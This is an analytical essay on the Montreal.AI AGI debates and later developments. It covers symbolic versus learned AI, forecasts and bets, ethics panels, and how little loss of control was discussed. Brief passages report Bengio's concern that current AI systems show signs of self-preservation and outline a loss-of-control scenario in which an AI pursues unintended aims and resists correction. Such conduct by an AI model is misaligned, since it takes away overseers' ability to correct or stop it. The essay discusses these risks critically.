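4. The slow solver's answers become training material for the fast one, which gradually learns to manage similar grids alone.

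The design saves effort on easy cases and improves with use. But it depends heavily on step 2, where the arbiter has to detect when a problem lies outside the fast solver's experience. Networks often give wrong answers with high confidence in those cases, and if the arbiter is a trained network, it may have the same weakness. SOFAI also assigns machine learning to fast thinking and symbols to slow thinking, which is close to the division Kahneman had warned about two years earlier.

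### Schmidhuber and Clune

Two of the sixteen speakers were more optimistic about current methods than the rest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep learning pioneer, said that researchers had addressed many of the supposed gaps in systems from earlier decades, and that the main remaining obstacle was computing cost. He emphasized meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. His claim about cost is hard to test, because one can blame any failure on computers still being too expensive.

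Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia, had a more detailed plan. In his view, researchers were building AI by hand, inventing one component after another and then facing the enormous job of fitting them together. He wanted "AI-generating algorithms" to do this instead. An outer loop would search through possible AI agents, test how well they learn, and keep improving them. In 2019 he had given the idea three pillars:

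- automatic search for better network architectures;
- automatic search for better learning algorithms;
- automatic creation of the environments and data in which agents learn.

Clune cited Darwinian evolution, a search that had produced the human mind, as evidence that this could work. He admitted that evolution was "very expensive and inefficient", and because it took billions of years, it gives little indication of the resources an artificial search would need. A fourth pillar, new in 2022, was meant to make the search more efficient. Agents would first learn from human data, such as years of video of people doing a task, so they would not have to discover everything from scratch.

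This plan does not rule out symbols. A search over architectures might well find that machinery for variables is useful, and then Clune and Marcus could both claim to have been right. Clune has kept working on the idea. Fortune (2025) covered his work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a project on AI that improves its own code. In May 2026 he announced Recursive, a company founded to build AI that experiments on how to improve itself.

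At the debate he also asked the sceptics why researchers should give up on scaling now and add more structure, as quoted in *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022). He argued that GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT each had fewer flaws than the model before, and that the "same playbook, just scaled up" had fixed those flaws.

It was a good question, since sceptics had often treated each model's mistakes as signs of a permanent limit. Choi disputed the middle step. She said ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model and had improved because of a huge amount of human feedback. In such training, people write or rank answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. Choi mentioned rumours that OpenAI had spent over $10 million on the feedback. She also denied that ChatGPT was really better. George did not agree that the flaws were fewer, but accepted that the systems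 were improving, which he said was true of many algorithms.

Choi was right that the latest step in Clune's sequence was not just scaling. But human feedback is still a way of training a neural network, and it adds no rules or variables. Her reply therefore did not refute Clune's broader claim that deep learning could reach AGI without a new paradigm. VentureBeat reported that Clune expected deep learning to need "some key enhancements" on the way.

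### A bet without terms

Clune put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and defined AGI as AI capable of more than 50% of economically valuable human work. Marcus answered, "I'll take your bet". They do not seem to have published a stake, a judge or a test.

The terms of a bet would have been hard to define. "By 2030" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. Half of all work could mean half of the tasks, the hours or the wages, and it could refer to the jobs of 2022 or to those that exist when the bet is settled. Clune thought AGI by 2030 was less likely than not, so by his own estimate an even-money bet on it would have been a bad one. If the chance of AGI was 30%, a fair bet would have required Marcus to put up $7 for every $3 of Clune's.

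Marcus has been more careful on other occasions. Earlier in 2022, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on whether an AI would meet at least three of five conditions (Marcus, 2022). Later, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. For the bet to be fair, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident that AI will succeed (10 ÷ 11).

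Neither outcome would refute Clune's forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, because both are reasonably likely under it. The outcome could still help to compare his forecast with another. If a sceptic had said 3%, the arrival of AGI by 2030 would favour Clune by ten to one, while its absence would favour the sceptic only slightly, by 97 to 70. Marcus did not give a number, so his view can't be compared with Clune's in this way.

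### The evidence by late 2026

Developers have done much more since 2022 than make models larger. They use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, typically by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They also let models work longer before answering and run them as agents, with ordinary software around them. Longer working time is arguably a form of scaling, since it adds computing power to the same design, but the reward-based training and the surrounding software are additions to the original recipe. Choi's doubt about GPT-6 is hard to judge because the GPT-6 that OpenAI eventually built was not simply a larger GPT-3. Reinforcement learning has proved very useful as a training method, but that does not confirm Sutton's theory of intelligence.

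The clearest recent gain is on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the test came out, humans could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). Such a large gain in eight months makes the 2022 picture of a fixed ceiling look implausible. But the same model scored about thirty points higher when only the setup changed, so the result does not measure scaling.

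Results on real work are less impressive. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts, miss the key findings, and prefer their own output to better human work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. These are demanding tasks from one organisation, and Clune's threshold of half of all valuable work includes many easier ones. Even so, the results show that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. 80,000 Hours' *What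 the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls this gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

Forecasters still disagree widely. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel wrote that month in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Both were forecasting more capable AI than Clune was, and his 30% estimate, which sounded bold in 2022, now looks fairly moderate.

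Marcus named four missing abilities. His objection about reasoning has weakened most, because language models now do research-level mathematics. His objections about abstraction and compositionality have weakened too, given the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the long, nested arguments that mathematical proofs require. A supporter of hybrids can credit some of this progress to proof checkers and other tools, which reopens the dispute over definitions. Factuality is harder to judge, because a model can excel at puzzles and proofs and still invent facts about the world.

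Choi's warning in 2022 that nobody knew the extent of the edge cases has held up better, and Epoch AI's results are close to what she would have expected. Hooker's argument has hardly weakened, because the success of neural networks on chips designed for them cannot show what other methods would have achieved with the same investment. The approach George compared to an airship has not failed, but developers have changed so much of it that it no longer tests whether scale alone would have been enough.

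## Who was invited and how risk was discussed

Speakers at the two panel events spent most of their time on how to build more intelligent machines. The share of panels about the consequences grew from one of three in 2020, on trust, to two of five in 2022, on ethics and policy. The speakers came from many fields, but the organisers do not seem to have invited anyone mainly for work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

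### The speakers

In 2020 seven people spoke on architecture, five on neuroscience and psychology, and four on trust, according to Montreal.AI's event page. The 2022 programme, *AI DEBATE 3*, lists its sixteen speakers without dividing them among the panels, and several spoke more than once. Only Choi and Rossi appeared in both years, so 30 people filled the 32 places. The biographies in Futurium's *Moving AI Forward* (2020) and the press coverage of 2022 allow a rough grouping by main field:

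| Field | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | 9: Choi, Lamb, Li, Mitchell, Ness, Pearl, Rossi, Stanley, Sutton | 10: Choi, Clune, d'Avila Garcez, Ferrucci, George, Goertzel, Hooker, Lee, Rossi, Schmidhuber |
| Neuroscience | 3: Koch, Marblestone, Tsao | 1: Kording |
| Psychology | 3: Kahneman, Kidd, Tversky | 0 |
| Linguistics | 0 | 1: Chomsky |
| Economics | 0 | 1: Brynjolfsson |
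| Law, politics and policy | 1: Calo | 3: Kaspersen, Rempel Garner, Sheffield |

Some of them would fit in two rows. George also works in neuroscience, for example, and Lee runs a venture capital firm.

Among the 2020 speakers, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Google, has the biography most closely related to alignment. Futurium mentions her interest in steering AI "towards positive goals". In 2022, Clune and Choi both talked about aligning AI with human values, but their main talks were about AI-generating algorithms and common sense. This limited attention to alignment is surprising for an event called "The AGI Debate", because alignment researchers had been studying for years what could go wrong with AGI.

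### Bias and trust in 2019 and 2020

Risk was not an advertised topic in 2019. The reading lists on the event's page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, cover learning, causation and innate knowledge, and Smith's short account of the evening does not mention risk. The announcement in Pressenza did mention Bengio's concern about AI's effects on society, and someone may well have raised the subject during the two hours of conversation and audience questions.

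The 2020 panel on trust dealt mainly with bias. According to Synced, Celeste Kidd, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how people form beliefs, argued that a biased system both harms people directly and changes what its users believe. Suppose an image search for "engineer" returns mostly pictures of men. Someone who sees these results every day may come to expect engineers to be men, and will not lose that expectation when the company fixes the search. Kidd called such harms likely irreparable. This makes bias more serious than an ordinary software fault, though how much more depends on how strongly such systems shape beliefs.

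Kidd also said it was "a terrifying time for ethics in AI". Three weeks earlier Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Mitchell, had left the company. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The dispute centred on a research paper Mitchell had co-written. Kidd concluded that private interests would not support diversity and inclusion, and objected to a "homogeneous narrow-minded minority" controlling such influential algorithms.

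Mitchell described her work with Gebru. They wanted developers to use foresight, which means thinking about a system's likely effects at every stage of building it. They also wanted to stop what she called "bias laundering", in which human judgements enter a system through its training data, its structure and the processing of its output, and the result then looks neutral because it comes from a machine. Her remedy was to include people with different backgrounds from the start. A single departure from one company does not prove Kidd's general claim about private interests, but it shows the weakness of relying on ethics teams whose employer can overrule them.

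The other two speakers on the panel were Ryan Calo, a law professor who said in the title of his talk that AI policy is "not just a matter of principles", and Rossi, who spoke on making AI more general and trustworthy. At the end of the night Marcus asked everyone where they wanted AI to go. In gigasquid's paraphrase, one speaker hoped that costs and benefits would be shared around the world, and another that humans would still have something to add after AI had mastered a field.

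### Ethics and policy in 2022

The fullest account of the 2022 event is *Machines that think like humans*, a repost of Tiernan Ray's report for ZDNet. It shows that the old dispute about rules and learning came up again on the ethics panel, when Clune and Rossi disagreed about whether to program explicit values into machines.

Clune opposed coding ethics into AI by hand for two reasons. He expected learned systems to vastly outperform hand-coded ones, and society to adopt the most powerful AI available. He also said that nobody knows how to program ethics, citing Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which keep going wrong in Asimov's stories. He preferred to train AI with human feedback on a "never-ending stream" of examples, debates and edge cases. Rossi answered that a system cannot get values from data alone. She wanted a neurosymbolic approach that combined human data with rules, so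 that people could at some point see the values from outside.

Clune was probably right that no list of rules would cover every case. But his first reason is a prediction about what people will buy, and it doesn't show that learned values are safe. People giving feedback can miss a mistake or a deception. Rossi's demand for visible values addresses that problem, provided the written rules control what the system does. Ferrucci added that an explanation is not enough, because a machine can explain a decision that is still horrible. He wanted people to agree on the values in advance.

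Choi asked whose values AI systems would reflect. She gave examples of dangerous suggestions from ChatGPT, then described Delphi, a research prototype that adds a model of common-sense morality to a language model. She wanted safe systems to respect different cultures and recognise when people disagree about what is right. According to Stevenson, d'Avila Garcez argued for sustainable AI that used less energy. D'Avila Garcez also wanted researchers to judge systems by more than accuracy, including by whether a system's explanation accurately described what it did.

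Other speakers were more worried about power. Anja Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council asked who gets to decide about AGI. She said that data and algorithms were redistributing power, that people who spoke up were being bullied, and that current incentives favoured replacing humans over improving their lives. She also warned that attempts to address AI's problems can become a "governance invisibility cloak" that hides those problems.

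Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made a related argument about jobs, which he calls the Turing Trap. He imagined that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built robots that did all the work of ancient Greece. People would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and woven cloth, but no modern medicine or aeroplanes, because the robots would only have done what people already did. Living standards can rise much further only if machines help people do new things. He added that automation drives down wages and concentrates economic power, yet technologists, industrialists and policymakers all have incentives to favour it.

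The Daedalus example assumes that the Greeks would not have used their free time to invent anything. Historically, automating old work has often freed people for new work. His point about power does not depend on that assumption. If employers can replace workers cheaply, the workers have less to bargain with, even if the economy grows.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive who was usually optimistic about AI, said he would "debate myself". He was most worried about misinformation aimed at individuals. *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* quotes him on a "fundamental misalignment of interests" between companies that want people to keep clicking and the people themselves. A company with a powerful language model could work out what would persuade each customer and mislead them for profit. Lee said he could usually imagine a technical fix for AI's side effects, but not for this one.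 He also feared that small groups could use the same tools to disrupt elections, which he called "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the consultancy that had used Facebook data for political advertising.

Clune gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. He thought the greatest danger was that "unscrupulous actors" would build it, especially as language models became easier to train. In VentureBeat's *What we learned about AI and deep learning in 2022* (2022), he warned that neither scientists nor society was ready for AGI that soon. He wanted a plan for its arrival, and asked who would write it and how everyone on the planet could agree to it.

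Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, doubted that governments were ready for AGI. She said they reacted too slowly and that their efforts were mostly narrow and punitive. When she tried to pass a bill on Web3, internet technologies based on blockchains, it became a partisan fight, and she did not want that to happen with AGI. Angela Sheffield, of the technology firm Raft, said officials needed specific proposals they could criticise, and that telling them AGI was still some way off did not help them write laws. She also hoped AI could help detect nuclear weapons programmes and improve military command and control. Using AI in command and control is itself risky, because an error could be catastrophic.

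### How far loss of control came up

Most of these dangers involve people misusing AI, or companies and governments handling it badly. In a loss of control, the AI system itself instead pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. A full argument for taking this risk seriously has to cover how training could produce such aims, why a capable system might resist correction, and why its makers might fail to notice in time.

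Three speakers came close to the subject. Clune said that "the stakes couldn't be higher" and that people had to align AI's values with their own. Rempel Garner pointed out that governments assume humans are "the apex of mastery", and said they should imagine a world where that is no longer true. Lee compared AI to electricity and told students to develop a "circuit breaker" along with it. But the long ZDNet account records none of them setting out the steps of the argument, and the argument does not appear in Marcus's list of each speaker's worries.

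These accounts are summaries, which can be misleading. VentureBeat's 2022 article covers Clune's warning but leaves out the ethics and policy panels. Its *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021* leaves out the 2020 panel on trust, so someone reading only that article would think nobody had mentioned Gebru. Ray's account is much fuller, at about 8,000 words by Marcus's estimate, but three and a half hours of talk at an ordinary 150 words a minute comes to more than 30,000. Ray could easily have left out a passing remark about losing control of AI, but is much less likely to have left out a whole talk on it, so the subject was probably marginal in 2022.

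### Short talks and a moderator with a side

Many of the speakers had too little time to defend a position. Pearl had three minutes in 2020, and five days later he published what he would have said in six. In the longer script he had room to raise an objection to his own definition of "deep understanding". He admits that making what his causal models can do the standard for everyone else "may sound like cheating". He answers that causal reasoning is so deeply involved in language, justice and science that it makes a good test case for theories of understanding.

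The talks were only part of the programme. Sixteen three-minute talks take 48 minutes, a fifth of the four-hour 2020 event. The 2022 event had 210 minutes for 16 speakers, about 13 minutes each, but that time also had to cover questions, introductions and a break.

More seriously, the panels did not require people who disagreed to answer each other. On the 2020 neuroscience panel, Christof Koch gave a talk called "Don't look (anymore) at neuroscience for help with AI" and Adam Marblestone gave one called "Leveraging neuro-technology for AI". Half an hour of discussion between them might have been more useful than five short talks. The 2022 event was livelier, and Marcus wrote that "sparks flew" when Schmidhuber and Clune expressed their optimism.

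Marcus also moderated a dispute in which he was a leading participant. In 2022 he opened with a history of AI in which enthusiasts had ridiculed the sceptics, and gave the second talk himself. He later accepted Clune's bet, and introduced Schmidhuber by attacking the "myth" that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had pioneered deep learning. He did all this openly, so viewers could allow for it. Gigasquid thought he was a capable moderator in 2020, and he gave time to people who disagreed with him, including Sutton and Clune.

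The choice of speakers probably slanted the 2022 event more than anything he said during it. By his own account, only two of the sixteen were notably optimistic about current techniques. Ken Stanley of OpenAI had been on the 2020 panel, but nobody represented the company in 2022, even though the speakers kept returning to its ChatGPT. George, the DeepMind researcher on the panel, was there to warn against relying on scale.

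Marcus justified having so many speakers by arguing that the subject needs many disciplines. He said in 2020 that it takes a village to raise an AI that is "ethical, robust, and trustworthy", and repeated the point in 2022. He was right that a debate among computer scientists alone would have missed a great deal, including Kidd's argument about beliefs and Brynjolfsson's about wages. But the same reasoning supports inviting alignment researchers, and neither panel event had one.

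### The Munk Debate and the IJCAI panel

Six months after the last Montreal.AI event, a different organisation made existential risk the whole subject of a debate. On 22 June 2023, a sold-out audience in Toronto heard four speakers argue over the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. (She is not related to the 2020 debate's Margaret Mitchell.)

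FIPA's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI* reports Tegmark's argument that an AI with goals could persuade and manipulate people, research more powerful bioweapons, or design even more intelligent systems. LeCun had told The Hub before the debate that making AI safe was an engineering problem. The central question is whether engineers would be able to learn from their failures. They made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, but that method does not work if the first serious failure is irreversible.

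Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The closing vote shifted a few points towards LeCun and Mitchell, but a majority still supported the motion. A vote like this measures how persuasive the speakers were to the people who bought tickets. It is also hard to interpret, because "poses an existential threat" could mean that extinction is likely or only that it is possible, so two people who both put the chance at 2% could vote on opposite sides.

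Even so, the format had advantages over the Montreal panels. Each side had to defend its position against an opponent. It also revealed a division that the Montreal series had not brought out, which was that Bengio and LeCun agreed on deep learning but disagreed about its dangers. A person's view of neural networks and symbols is therefore a poor guide to their view of risk.

A panel in Montreal on 22 August 2025 came closer to the subject of Boucher's series. IJCAI's *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced a discussion of timelines, definitions, evaluation, and the implications for safety and governance, with time for questions. The four panellists, including Bengio, were all AI researchers, so the panel lacked the range of disciplines that Marcus valued, but each speaker had more time. Discussing safety alongside forecasts makes sense because the time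 left to prepare depends on when AGI arrives.

### Bengio and Marcus on risk since 2022

Bengio's priorities changed a lot after 2019. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI* reports that he told an audience in Montreal that humans were still smarter overall than AI tools, but that future systems could soon get out of control. At a later TIME summit, the moderator introduced him as someone who wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI like pandemics and nuclear war.

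Bengio has since concentrated on a technical remedy, which he calls "scientist AI". At a panel in Davos, summarised in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, he proposed training systems to make honest predictions, as scientific laws do, instead of imitating human behaviour. He was concerned that current systems already showed signs of self-preservation. The hope is that a system that only predicts has no goals of its own to protect. However, someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, and then connect it to software that carries out the answer. Bengio founded a research organisation, LawZero, to develop safer AI, and was due to give an update on its work in July 2026, according to HCI International's *A New Pathway to Safe Advanced AI* (2026).

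Marcus's concerns have been more about the near future. In 2018 he thought apocalyptic worries about AI belonged to science fiction. By the end of 2022 he was "deeply worried" about misinformation, as he wrote in the same article in which he doubted that current methods would produce reasoning or factuality. In 2023 he signed the same open letter as Bengio and told a US Senate subcommittee that powerful AI systems should have to pass a safety review before wide release.

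A critic can consistently think that AI is both overrated and dangerous. A propagandist needs a system that writes fluently and cheaply, but does not need it to be truthful. Unreliability is also dangerous if people trust a system with medical advice or legal work. Choi, for example, doubted in 2022 that language models were close to AGI because nobody knew the extent of their failures. At a later panel with Bengio, covered by RCR Wireless, she gave much the same reason for caution: "We do not know the limits". She wanted far more funding for research on how AI systems develop goals and which safety measures work.

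Doubts about current AI's abilities matter more for loss of control, because a system has to be very capable before its makers are unable to stop it. In 2022, someone who thought language models could not reason had a fair excuse for leaving that danger to the next generation of researchers. That excuse is much weaker now that the models do research-level mathematics.
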